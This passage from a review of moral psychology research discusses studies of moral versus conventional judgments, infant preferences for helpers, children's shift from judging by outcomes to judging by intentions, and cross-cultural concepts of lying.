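However, these students saw some harm in spitting. When they rated their agreement from 1 to 7, the average was 4.6 for the claim that it caused suffering and 5.7 for the claim that it was unfair. The Chinese results are therefore stronger evidence that people can treat bad manners as seriously as assault than that people condemn acts without a victim. *Moralization East and West* later found that Chinese participants were only slightly more inclined than Americans and Lithuanians to moralize the kinds of offenses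 that Haidt's theory covers.

Turiel and his colleagues had met the same difficulty when they asked about incest in their 1991 interviews. Many students said that incest was wrong, in other countries too, and that no law or custom could change this. But they usually explained their view by appealing to normality, biology, religion or tradition, not to harm, justice or rights.

These were moral judgments by Turiel's own criteria, but he and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for judgments about harm, fairness and rights. Researchers can define their terms as they like, though under this definition no interview could show that someone's moral judgment was about anything else.

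### Spitting at the dinner table

If people can show the moral pattern without seeing harm, strong feeling may produce it. Nichols (2002) tested this with disgust. In one of his stories, a dinner guest spits into his water and then drinks it. Nichols asked participants whether this would be OK if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Their answers resembled their answers about hitting more than their answers about wearing pajamas to school, and the reason they gave was that spitting in the water was disgusting. In a second experiment, people who were less easily disgusted were more likely to say it would be OK if the hosts allowed it.

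Nichols also tested children. Kelly and colleagues report that the American children said disgusting breaches of manners were serious, wrong whatever an authority said, and wrong elsewhere too. College students gave the first two answers but did not think the rules held everywhere, so the children's answers fit the moral pattern more fully. The children may have felt more disgust than the students, or they may have known less about how much table manners vary.

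Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated the spitting experiment and also asked whether anyone was negatively affected, which Nichols had not. Seventy-one percent of participants said the other guests were. These people were more likely to say that Bill should not spit even with the hosts' permission. In another experiment, the researchers measured participants' sensitivity to disgust two weeks before telling them the stories, so that the stories could not affect the measurement. Measured this way, disgust did not predict whether people thought the act would stay wrong without a rule against it, but harm did. Royzman (2011) summarizes the 2009 research as showing that harm, broadly construed, was the best predictor of whether people moralized spitting at the table and sibling incest.

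This is a serious problem for Nichols, because his story was supposed to involve no harm. But the harm that participants saw may have been that Bill disgusted the other guests. Someone who thinks spitting is revolting will expect the guests to be revolted, so harm and disgust are hard to separate in a story about a dinner party. A story about a man who spits into his own glass while alone at home would be a better test.

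Disgust does not seem to distinguish a special class of harmless offenses either. *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology* reports that people typically judged purity offenses that posed no health risk to be slightly immoral at most. They also rated violations of other people's autonomy as more disgusting than violations of purity.

### Whipping, spanking and slavery

Turiel's theory also predicts that harmful offenses will produce the moral pattern, but for decades researchers tested this only with schoolyard offenses. Kelly and colleagues tested other kinds of harmful offenses in an online survey of 1,635 adults. Each participant read two versions of a story and said whether the act was OK in each.

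In one story, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Many participants said this was OK on a cargo ship 300 years ago, when almost everyone accepted whipping, but not on a modern American ship. Other stories changed whether the rules allowed the act. The table gives the percentage of participants who said the act was OK.

| Act | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A sergeant physically abuses elite trainees in mock interrogations | 58 | 9 |
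| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| A teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

If everyone thought harm was wrong regardless of authority, the two columns would be the same. Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people do not treat harmful acts this way, which is true of the first three acts in the table. But about 80 percent or more of participants said whipping, prisoner abuse and hair-pulling were wrong even when allowed, as Turiel would expect. The difference in the slavery story was also small. Only 11 percent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 percent said it was OK in the American South.

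The stories that fit Turiel's theory worst gave people a reason to think the harm was justified. The boy had been hitting his classmates, and the trainees might face a real interrogation one day. Permission may also affect whether the victim consented. A soldier who joins a course where instructors have permission to abuse trainees may have accepted the abuse, but a soldier whose sergeant defies orders has not. Some participants may therefore have objected to the sergeant's disobedience or the lack of consent rather than to the harm itself. Participants' answers also often depended on which version they read first, which makes the exact percentages less reliable.

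The survey also provided some evidence against Nichols. Seventy-four percent of participants said that it was OK for people in foreign cultures to eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, while 56 percent said the same of a group in Northern California. If strong feeling leads people to apply a rule everywhere, disgust at cannibalism should have made them condemn it in both cases. However, the researchers assumed that cannibalism disgusted participants and did not measure their disgust.

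Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked people in seven societies about similarly grave acts, including wife beating and rape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. This is weaker than saying the acts were not wrong. A person might think whipping sailors was always wrong but blame an eighteenth-century officer less, because almost everyone around him accepted it.

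One reply to both studies is that people make moral judgments about unjust harm, not about harm in general. Paulo Sousa and others developed this view, and Berniūnas and colleagues illustrate it with the example of a dentist. If he hurts a patient to repair a tooth, he has done nothing wrong, but if he causes the same pain to steal a gold tooth, he has. On this view, someone who says that whipping was OK in the past may think that the sailor deserved it. Piazza and Sousa replied to Fessler's team in 2016 that people's moral judgments do not weaken with distance when injustice is involved. Fessler and colleagues answered that the critics had misunderstood them.

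The Mongolian results give this view some support. Students who saw unfairness in an act were slightly more likely to give the moral pattern, while seeing harm made no significant difference. But "unjust" is close to "wrong," so this explanation may only restate the judgment. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask whether the sailor deserved the whipping, or had agreed to the ship's rules, separately from whether it was OK to whip him.

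Kelly's and Fessler's teams surveyed only adults, and the participants in Royzman's experiments and the Mongolian and Chinese studies were also adults. These results can therefore challenge Turiel's claim that the criterion judgments identify moral judgments at any age, but not his claim that four-year-olds treat hitting and pajamas differently. They also don't show how adults came to make exceptions for discipline, military training or the distant past. Children may begin with a simple rule against hurting people and learn the exceptions later. But some preschoolers in Smetana's research already accepted that teachers could permit hitting or teasing, so children may make some exceptions from early on.

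### Learning that a harmless act is wrong

In 2012, Rottman and Kelemen studied how children learn rules against harmless acts. They showed seven-year-olds pictures of aliens doing unfamiliar things with no obvious victim. The acts were invented, so the children could not have learned rules about them at home. The researchers varied whether the children felt disgusted and whether they heard that the aliens' behavior was unnatural, and found that children could quickly come to see such acts as wrong.

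Rottman's 2017 research on testimony helps separate the influence of children's feelings from that of what adults tell them. An adult could turn seven-year-olds against an unfamiliar act just by calling it disgusting or saying that they were angry about it. Stating a moral principle against the act worked even better, but making the children feel disgusted did not turn them against it. Nichols may still be right that disgust affects how seriously people take a rule they already have, but these children seem to have learned the rule from what adults said.

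The children's explanations in Haidt's study fit this. In Recife, children mentioned harm, rights, justice or freedom in only 13 to 15 percent of their explanations of the supposedly harmless stories. In 22 to 23 percent, they restated a rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." A child who had learned the rule by hearing it might well answer this way, but so might a child who had a better reason and couldn't put it into words.

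However, children who learn from one adult that the aliens' behavior is wrong might change their minds when another adult says it is fine, as they do about pajamas. To find out whether testimony can teach a moral rule in Turiel's sense, researchers would have to teach children the rule, then ask whether the act would still be wrong if that adult allowed it or if the aliens lived somewhere else.

If the children said yes, they may have assumed that the act must hurt someone and added it to the acts they already think are wrong everywhere. *Representations of moral violations* proposes something similar about people in general, that they largely agree about what moral violations are like but differ over which acts count as moral violations. Alternatively, the children may have acquired a new value, such as purity or respect for the flag, that has nothing to do with harm. Convincing them that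 the act hurts nobody should weaken their condemnation in the first case but not in the second.

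## Accidents and bad intentions

When an action doesn't turn out as the person intended, as with Piaget's accidental ink stain, young children tend to judge by what happened and older children by what the person meant. Psychologists call this the outcome-to-intent shift, and most of it happens between the ages of four and eight. They disagree about whether children are acquiring a new idea of wrongdoing or getting better at applying one they have had since infancy.

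### Before children can talk

If infants already prefer people who mean well, it would be surprising if four-year-olds had no concept of intention. The best-known evidence for this preference in infants is a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper.

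In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the hill study in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old and included 567 in the results. Only 49 percent chose the helper. When the characters pushed a lifeless object instead of a climber, 56 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The paper also reported that infants who had watched until they lost interest were more likely to choose the helper, but according to a later correction, this result applied only to the lifeless object.

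This is strong evidence against the hill result but weaker evidence against infant preferences in general. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* points out that the laboratories showed a video, while the original infants saw a live show. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis covering 4,036 infants and toddlers, estimates that 64 percent prefer the helpful character and finds that results differ between live shows and films. It also finds smaller effects in larger studies, so 64 percent may be too high.

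Infants can still show the effect when they watch a video. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants a film over Zoom. In the film, a toy bear keeps dropping its ball. One rabbit rolls the ball back to the bear, and another runs off with it. Afterward, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit.

The preference was much weaker when one rabbit behaved inconsistently. Another 48 infants saw one rabbit that acted the same way every time and another that acted one way four times and the opposite way once. Only 27 looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more. A further group, who saw the inconsistent act first, showed no preference. If infants cannot combine one bad act with four good ones, they may be far from able to combine a bad result with a good intention.

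Infants may also be reacting to something simpler than help. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* argues that the puppet shows contain eye-catching events, such as the climber bouncing happily at the top of the hill, and reports that changing these events easily shifted infants' choices. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that infants who see one puppet help another may learn about the relationship between the two rather than the helper's character.

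Toddlers seem to form expectations about character. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) showed children aged 12 to 24 months a scene with an aggressor, a victim, and either a protector or a bystander. One of the characters then divided resources between two others. The children expected protectors and victims to divide them equally but had no clear expectation of bystanders. They expected aggressors to be unfair in the first experiment but not in the second.

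None of these studies separates intentions from outcomes, because the helper both means well and does good. Hamlin separated them in 2013 and reported that eight-month-olds preferred a character who tried to help and failed over one who did good without meaning to. This infant result matters most for understanding children's shift from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions. It comes from one laboratory and a line of research with a mixed replication record, so it makes an early concern with intentions plausible but does not establish it.

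### Naughty or punishable

Cushman and colleagues, including Susan Carey, looked for signs that the moral concept itself changes. They suggest that preschoolers have a single idea of wrongness and deserved punishment, which splits when children begin to base wrongness on intentions. This proposal resembles Carey's account of weight and density.

The proposal comes from research on adults. Two nannies might each thoughtlessly leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day while they buy groceries. If the vents happen to stay open in one car but close in the other, the first infant is fine and the second dies. Cushman (2008) found that adults tend to judge such acts about equally wrong but would punish the second nanny much more severely.

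According to Cushman's two-process model, adults judge in two ways at once. They trace a harm back to whoever caused it, and they consider what the person wanted or knew. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the person's state of mind, while judgments about punishment also depend on whether the person caused harm.

The two processes can interfere with each other. When a man shoots at someone and misses, people want him punished less if lightning then kills the intended victim than if the victim survives. On the two-process model, the death prompts people to look for its cause, and because they find that the lightning caused it, they blame the gunman less. This would be hard to explain if people simply added up how bad his intention was and how much harm he did.

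This model suggests a way to test what changes in childhood. Children may already have the adult concept of wrongdoing and only need a better understanding of minds, or better executive function (the ability to hold information in mind and resist a first reaction). In that case, intentions should begin to affect judgments of wrongness and punishment at about the same time, because keeping track of what someone wanted is equally hard for both judgments. But if children acquire a new concept of wrongness, intentions should affect judgments of wrongness first and judgments of punishment later, once children think that only wrongdoers deserve to be punished.

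Cushman and colleagues tested this with 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard about one accident and one failed attempt. One pair of stories was about the ball and the mirror. In another pair, one boy steals an apple by accident when it rolls unnoticed into his shopping basket, and another boy tries to steal an apple but it rolls out of his basket. The researchers checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened. They then asked, in random order, whether he should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy."

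The clearest figures come from each child's first answer about the first story, before other questions could influence it. Across all ages, 53 percent of the children said someone who caused an accident should be punished, but 34 percent said he or she was naughty. For failed attempts, 56 percent said the character should be punished and 77 percent said he or she was naughty. Like adults, the children gave outcomes more weight when deciding whether someone should be punished than when deciding whether he or she was naughty.

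This difference grew with age. The researchers measured it by adding the gap between the two answers for accidents to the gap for failed attempts. The total was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five, 36 at six, 42 at seven and 46 at eight. The eight-year-olds' total works out to an average gap of 23 points for each kind of story.

Two further results suggest that the idea of naughtiness changes first. Older children were less likely to punish accidents, but this difference disappeared when the researchers took the children's views on naughtiness into account. The age difference in views on naughtiness remained when they took punishment into account. Children were also less likely to punish an accident if they had just said whether the character was naughty (30 percent) than if the punishment question came first (52 percent). Their answers about naughtiness hardly changed with the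 order (27 and 24 percent). The order of the questions had no such effect on four-year-olds.

The case for a new concept depends heavily on the four-year-olds, who found the task hardest. The researchers discarded 28 percent of the four-year-olds' responses because the children had misunderstood what someone wanted or did. Including these responses changed the results by less than four percentage points, which is reassuring. But the study compared children of different ages, so it cannot show that any one child's judgments of naughtiness changed before their judgments of punishment.

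The failed attempts also count against the idea that young children judge only by outcomes. When a failed attempt came first, about 70 percent of children at every age condemned it, although nothing bad had happened. Only judgments of accidents became more lenient with age. When the failed attempt came second, the pattern reversed, and the youngest children often excused the offender. Cushman and colleagues suggest that after hearing about a broken mirror, young children notice that the next mirror is unbroken. They offer this explanation tentatively because they had not predicted the result.

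The researchers propose that four-year-olds condemn failed attempts because young children react against "bad acts" as well as bad outcomes. The children might recognize a familiar kind of forbidden act, such as pushing someone, or they might recognize malice. If they recognize malice, they already think it is bad to mean harm. They would still have to learn that a person who meant no harm has an excuse, which is a smaller change than switching from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions.

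### The animal that likes being hit

Researchers can test whether children object to hitting itself or to the pain it causes by inventing an animal that enjoys being hit. Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996), in *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, told stories about animals to 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates. Some heard about a normal pet, which liked petting and disliked hitting. Others heard about an animal that liked hitting and disliked petting.

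According to Cushman and colleagues' summary, young children mostly thought it was acceptable to hit an animal that liked being hit. If they had been following a simple rule against hitting animals, they should have objected in both versions. In 2001, Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson extended this to emotional harm in *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations*, using stories such as one about a boy who is frightened when a friend gives him a puppy. They conclude that even three-year-olds can consider another person's unusual reactions when judging psychological harm.

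These studies give unusually clear evidence that the children's underlying value stayed fixed. Nobody had taught them any rules about this animal, and only its preferences changed between versions. The simplest explanation is that the children applied the same concern about suffering to different facts.

Contrary to the animal study, Weisberg and Leslie found in 2012 that young children mostly thought it was wrong to hit a person who could not feel hurt and never cried. Cushman and colleagues take this as support for their view that children condemn some acts in themselves, but they say the conflict between the two studies is unresolved.

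But the cases differ in more than one way. The animal enjoys being hit, while the person just isn't hurt by it and may still not want it. Children have also heard many times that they must not hit people, and they may doubt that hitting could never hurt a person. A story about a person who asks to be hit because it feels nice would be a closer match to the animal.

The animal stories also varied what the character intended. In one, a girl tries to pet the animal, but it jumps up and she hits it by mistake. In another, a girl tries to hit it, but it wiggles away and she ends up petting it. Zelazo and colleagues found that many three-year-olds based punishment on the outcome alone or the intention alone. Older participants were more likely to require both a bad outcome and a bad intention.

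Someone who requires both a bad intention and a bad outcome will not blame the girl who hurts the animal by accident or the girl who tries to hurt it and fails. On this account, children learn to combine intentions and outcomes, each of which already matters to some three-year-olds, rather than moving from one to the other. This could be an advance in reasoning without a new moral concept.

### Changing one question

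The same stories supplied some of the most frequently cited evidence that children ignore intentions. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew point out in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (2016) that 81 percent of the children in the 1996 study and 69 percent of those in the 2001 study judged whether the act was okay by its outcome alone. None judged it by intention alone. But 75 percent of the adults in the first study and 92 percent in the second also used only the outcome, which suggests a problem with the question.

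In the 1996 study, the question was "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?", where "dax" was the name of the animal. An adult who knows that the girl meant to pet the dax could still say no, because hitting hurts it. The question was a sensible way to find out whether children object to hitting or to pain, but it is a poor test of whether they blame the girl.

Nobes and colleagues told four of the stories to 138 English children and 31 adults. Each participant answered the original question for two stories. For the other two, they answered a question about the character, such as "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?" The table shows the percentage of judgments that followed the outcome instead of the intention. The last column shows the judgments about punishment that participants made after answering the question about the character.

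| Age | Is it okay to do this? | Is she good or bad? | Should she get in trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 97 | 46 | 45 |
| 5–6 | 95 | 29 | 47 |
| 7–8 | 95 | 16 | 30 |
| Adults | 98 | 12 | 19 |

With the original wording, adults seemed as focused on outcomes as four-year-olds. With the new wording, adults and older children mostly gave the opposite answer, while the youngest children were about evenly divided. Answers to the original question are therefore not good evidence that young children don't care about intentions. But the shift from outcomes to intentions still appeared with the new wording, as outcome-based judgments of the character fell from 46 percent at ages four and five to 16 percent at seven and eight.

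This criticism does not apply directly to the Boston study, which asked whether the child in the story was "bad" and "naughty," but that question has a different weakness. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that adults can approve of an act while disapproving of the person who did it, and the reverse. For example, people think worse of a chief executive who requests a marble table carved with his or her own likeness than of one who requests a cash bonus, although they consider neither request wrong. When a child says that a boy is not naughty, she may be judging his character without having decided whether he did something wrong. Cushman and colleagues therefore go somewhat beyond what they asked when they interpret such answers as evidence of a new concept of wrongness.

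The punishment question is also ambiguous. Parents usually discover the broken mirror without knowing what their son was trying to do, so a child who says he should get in trouble may be thinking about what the parents could reasonably conclude. To test this, whenever someone had judged punishment by the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked whether the girl's parents should tell her off if they found out that she had tried to stroke the dax. The four- and five-year-olds switched to judging by intention 72 percent of the time, and the adults 93 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the question may simply have reminded people of the intention.

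This may also explain the growing gap between the Boston children's judgments of naughtiness and punishment. An eight-year-old probably understands better than a four-year-old that parents cannot see what their son intended. She might therefore expect them to punish him for an accident even though she doesn't think he is naughty. Cushman and colleagues argue that a better understanding of minds could not produce the gap because both questions require the child to keep track of what the boy wanted. But if children are also thinking about what his parents know, the punishment question requires them to understand the parents' minds as well as the boy's.

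The gap is probably real. In the English results, outcomes influenced the two kinds of judgment about equally among children aged four and five, but influenced punishment judgments more than the other kind among those aged five and six and those aged seven and eight. This resembles the Boston pattern. However, the groups were small, and Nobes and colleagues found no evidence of a difference among adults.

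The two teams' results conflict more directly on the effect of question order. The Boston children punished accidents less when they considered naughtiness first, which Cushman and colleagues took as a sign that the new idea of wrongness limits punishment. In another study in 2016, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Moore found that children and adults relied more on intentions when the punishment question came first. Until this discrepancy is explained, the order effect is weak evidence for a new concept.

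### Making intentions easier to follow

If the continuity view is right, and young children mainly have trouble following intentions in complicated stories, simpler stories should help them judge by intention. Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian devised a task that made fewer demands on children's memory and attention, and found that three-year-olds could then judge by intention. This result is hard to explain if children acquire an intention-based idea of wrongness only at five or six.

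Some of the standard stories are complicated. In one from the 2001 study, a boy wants to give his friend a puppy, but a shopkeeper puts a tarantula in the gift box by mistake. To excuse the boy, a child has to understand that he doesn't know what is in the box. Nobes and colleagues cite a study in which only one of 16 three-year-olds and 14 of 21 four-year-olds passed a similar test of false belief. A child who thinks the boy knew about the tarantula will blame him for meaning to be cruel, and the researchers will record this as a judgment based on the outcome.

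In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (2017), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt tried to make the intentions in the same stories harder to overlook. Just before asking for a judgment, they asked why the accident had happened and what the character had tried to do, and corrected any wrong answers. The first experiment had 75 participants. In the second, which had 99, they also described the character as careful.

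Even the four- and five-year-olds now judged mainly by intention. In the second experiment, children from the age of five or six made judgments about punishment similar to those of adults. The youngest children still relied on outcomes more than older participants did, so these changes reduced the age difference but did not eliminate it.

The researchers mentioned carefulness because young children may assume that bad results come from carelessness. A child who blames a girl for spilling paint might think she should have held the can more tightly. That child agrees with adults that people should take care not to do damage, but has a different belief about how accidents happen. In an earlier study, Nobes and colleagues told preschoolers about a girl who drops a puppy. The preschoolers blamed her less if she had been holding it securely and it jumped than if she had been holding it with one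 hand.

Cushman and colleagues have another explanation. When the puppy jumps, it causes the fall, so a child who looks only for the cause of the harm will also blame the girl less. To separate the explanations, the fall would need to have the same physical cause in both stories. For example, the girl could trip over the same toy in each, but be looking carefully where she was going in one and staring out of the window in the other. A child concerned only with causes should blame her equally in both stories.

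Forgetting cannot explain all the outcome-based judgments. Just before the moral questions, the Boston researchers asked children what each character wanted, and they discarded the stories that children misunderstood. In the remaining stories, four-year-olds knew what the character wanted but still condemned accidents more than older children did.

Children may know what someone intended but still judge by the damage if it is more vivid. Gvozdic, Moutier, Dupoux and Buon reported in 2016 that, after training that warned them to "not focus too much" on the consequences, children aged five to eight judged much as adults do. This fits the view that they already had the right concept and needed help holding back their first reaction. But a child could also take an adult's warning as a hint about which answer is correct.

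The evidence now favors the continuity view's claim that children can condemn bad intentions by the age of three or four. The view is less successful at explaining why children who know that something was an accident still blame the person who caused it. They may not yet be able to ignore the damage, or they may not yet believe that an accident is a full excuse. If the second explanation is right, children's values would change as they develop, but this would be a smaller change than gaining the new concept that Cushman and colleagues describe.

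### Where intentions count for less

Adults do not rely on intentions equally everywhere, although both sides usually treat this reliance as the adult way of judging, which children sooner or later reach. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared adults in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People in every society took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much these mattered, and for which offenses, varied greatly.

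Outcomes count for more in some places, such as Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking. McNamara and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, found that Yasawan adults judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts and put more emphasis on outcomes than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. In a second study, the researchers got some Yasawans to think about thoughts before judging, and these participants judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

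Adults on Yasawa presumably understand accidents as well as adults in Boston do, so an immature understanding of minds probably doesn't explain why they judge by outcomes. The second study also shows that people who usually judge by outcomes may still be able to judge by intentions. The same may be true of a five-year-old who condemns an accident, which would explain why reminders about intentions change so many children's answers.

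But the comparison also makes it harder to explain the whole shift from judging by outcome to judging by intent as a result of better memory or attention. Children in Boston grow up among adults who ask "Did you mean to do it?" and often excuse them if the answer is no. They may learn from this both how to recognize an excuse and how much it should count. Children on Yasawa may learn to give the same excuse less weight as they get older, even as they get better at understanding other people's intentions.

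## What counts as a lie

A man who sends a stranger the wrong way to the station may have mixed up two streets, or he may have done it for fun. Adults would call him a liar only if he misled the stranger on purpose, but Piaget found that young children often call him one even if he made a mistake.

When Piaget interviewed children about what a lie was, some of the youngest said that swear words were lies. Slightly older children thought a lie was anything untrue, including an honest mistake. Children generally didn't reserve the word for falsehoods told on purpose until they were around ten. Piaget noticed that children between five and seven could often tell a mistake from a deliberate falsehood but still called both lies.

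Piaget thought young children judged how bad a lie was by the same literal standard. In one of his comparisons, a boy says he has seen a dog as big as a cow, and another boy falsely tells his mother that he got good marks at school. Many young children thought the first boy was naughtier, because nobody has ever seen a dog that big, but children do sometimes get good marks.

Peterson, Peterson and Seeto (1983), in *Developmental changes in ideas about lying*, tested people from the age of five to adulthood and found that use of the word "lie" narrows gradually with age. Five-year-olds usually called an unintended falsehood a lie. Older children did so less often, but some adults still did.

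The swear words suggest that "lie" may at first mean little more than "bad thing to say." In *Does valence matter?*, Wandrey, Quas and Lyon (2012) told 51 children aged four to six about characters who admitted or denied doing something good or bad. The children were better at picking out liars and truth-tellers when the act was good. Wandrey and colleagues conclude that young children at first apply "lie" to bad acts in general and "truth" to good ones. This would explain the swear words, but the result doesn't quite prove it, because a child who connects "truth" with anything good should also make mistakes about someone who denies a good deed.

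Children can recognize a false statement before they can reliably label it. In *Young children's competency to take the oath*, Lyon, Carrick and Quas (2010) asked four- to six-year-olds to accept or reject true and false statements, and even the youngest made almost no errors. Older children were better than younger ones at labeling the statements "the truth" or "a lie," and "good" or "bad." A four-year-old who misuses "lie" may therefore still understand that a statement was false.

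### The word and the blame

A five-year-old who calls an honest mistake a lie might condemn the speaker as she would any liar, or she might just be using the word more broadly than adults do. To find out which, Wimmer, Gruber and Perner (1984), in *Young children's conception of lying*, told young children stories in which someone with a false belief means to tell the truth but says something false. For example, a boy might tell his sister that the chocolate is in the cupboard because he doesn't know that their mother has moved it.

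Most of the children said that the mistaken speaker had lied, because what he said was false. But they judged him by what he had meant to do, and did not treat him like someone who had set out to deceive. The paper's subtitle calls the first pattern "lexical realism" and the second "moral subjectivism."

A child who calls the mistaken boy a liar but excuses him must have noticed that he meant well, or she would have no reason to excuse him. Her broad use of "lie" therefore can't come from overlooking his intention. Neither answer would mean much without the other. A child who calls him a liar and also blames him may not have understood that he was mistaken, while one who does neither may already use the word as adults do.

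It also shows that she does not condemn things simply because she calls them lies. She seems to believe something closer to "it is bad to trick people." Later she will stop calling honest mistakes lies, but her opinion of the boy and the chocolate need not change. In the case of the stolen coat, the child had to take back an accusation, but a child who learns the adult meaning of "lie" may only have to change how she uses the word.

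Other research supports the finding that preschoolers consider a speaker's intentions. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (2018) describes two experiments with German four- and five-year-olds in which nobody used the word "lie." In the first, an experimenter warned 24 children that if a toy elephant said anything wrong, she would take away an owl's gems and make the owl sad. The elephant then made an error such as calling a spoon a cat. The children rated this 3.29 on average, on a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), compared with 2.54 when the only loss would be a piece of paper that nobody wanted.

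In the second experiment, the elephant's false claim always did harm, but the elephant meant it to in only one version. The children judged the claim more harshly in that version. A spoon is so obviously not a cat that the elephant could hardly have deceived anyone, so the children were judging the elephant's intention separately from any deception.

But not every four-year-old judges this way. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 44 percent of four-year-olds rated deliberate lies as morally worse than unintended falsehoods. Children this age are still shifting from judging by outcome to judging by intent, and some who call a mistake a lie probably do blame the speaker for it.

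### Children who misread the speaker

These children may be misjudging what the speaker was trying to do. In Peterson's (1995) *The role of perceived intention to deceive in children's and adults' concepts*, children aged five to seven heard about a character who said something untrue because of a memory lapse. They then said whether he was lying, telling the truth or trying to tell the truth. Only the children who thought he wasn't trying to tell the truth called his statement a lie.

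On this evidence, some young children already have the adult concept of a lie but misunderstand the speaker. They would stop calling him a liar once they understood that he had forgotten. Peterson's result can't explain why a child would call someone a liar while giving him credit for his good intentions, as in the 1984 experiment. But it does mean that a count of the children who call a mistake a lie includes both those who use the word broadly and those who have misunderstood the story.

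Asking children to say yes or no to whether the boy lied may also exaggerate how broadly they use the word, because they can't answer that he was wrong but didn't lie. In the 1990s, Michael Siegal and Candida Peterson let preschoolers choose between "lie" and "mistake" and found that many could tell the two apart. Children who say yes to the simpler question may mean only that the statement was false.

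D'Esterre, Rizzo and Killen (2019), in *Unintentional and intentional falsehoods*, avoided the word "lie". They told 122 American children aged four to ten about a class that needed drinks for a field trip. In one story, Sam forgets to pack his drinks, and his brother puts them in his backpack while Sam sleeps. The next day Sam tells the teacher he has no drinks and so claims one of two spare ones. In another, Taylor packs his own drinks and then tells the teacher the same thing. The researchers asked whether it was OK for each boy to say this, what he thought he was doing, and whether he should get in trouble.

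Children who did better on tests of false belief judged Sam more favorably than Taylor. The best predictor was a test about a false belief with moral consequences, which predicted their judgments even after the researchers controlled for age and performance on an ordinary false-belief test. As with the tarantula in the gift box, a child may blame Sam only because she thinks he knew what was inside. However, these are correlations, and children who understand false beliefs well may also be better at following a long story.

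### Lying about a good deed

The lies so far have been accidental or selfish, but children must also judge people who deliberately say something false for a reason adults approve of, such as modesty. Kang Lee and colleagues studied this in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling* (1997), which compared children aged seven, nine and eleven. They chose China because people there put more emphasis on modesty, which may lead someone to deny having done something good.

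tutor2u's *Lee et al. (1997)* (2021), a set of study notes, gives an example of the stories. Alex stays in at recess and tidies the classroom for his teacher. When she asks who did it, he answers, "I did not do it." In other stories, a child owns up to a good deed, or lies or tells the truth about a bad one. The 120 Chinese and 108 Canadian children rated the deed and then the statement on a seven-point scale from three red stars (very, very good) to three black crosses (very, very naughty).

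The two groups largely agreed that it was good to admit a bad deed and naughty to lie about one. Canadian children also generally rated Alex's denial negatively, but Chinese children's ratings of such denials went from negative to positive with age. Older Chinese children were also less enthusiastic about children who truthfully took credit.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (*Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, 2001) found the same pattern in Taiwan. Because Taiwan and mainland China have very different political, economic and educational systems, they attribute the pattern to traditional values that children in both places learn at home and at school. According to tutor2u, the two studies differ slightly on Canadian children, who became less negative about modest lies as they got older in the earlier study but disapproved of them at every age in the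 later one.

### The concept, the value or the ranking

Chinese and Canadian children might disagree about Alex because they have different concepts of a lie, value honesty differently, or give honesty a different priority when it conflicts with modesty.

In the 2001 study, the researchers also asked children whether each statement was a lie or the truth. Most children in both cultures identified the lies as lies, including those about good deeds. An eleven-year-old in Taiwan could therefore call Alex's denial a lie and still approve of it. Chinese children also condemned lies about misdeeds much as Canadian children did, so it is hard to argue that they care little about honesty. The most likely difference, at least among children, is which values take priority.

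*Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2001) reports that Canadian adults classed a denial like Alex's as a lie but Chinese adults did not. The Chinese adults also rated the denial positively and rated telling the truth about the good deed negatively. If the children in the other studies grew up to think like these adults, they first came to approve of modest lies and only later stopped calling them lies. Calling something a lie condemns it, so the word may come to seem wrong for something people admire. But no one followed the same people from childhood, and the adults grew up in a different China from the children. The Chinese word for "lie" may also fit a modest denial less well than the English one does.

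Alternatively, Chinese adults may think a modest denial deceives nobody. If everyone in a class knows that a well-mannered pupil will deny having tidied up, the teacher may hear "I did not do it" as a polite formula, much as people hear "I'm fine." Then the two cultures could share both the concept and the value but differ over the factual question of whether the listener is deceived. Researchers could help test this by asking participants whether the teacher believed Alex.

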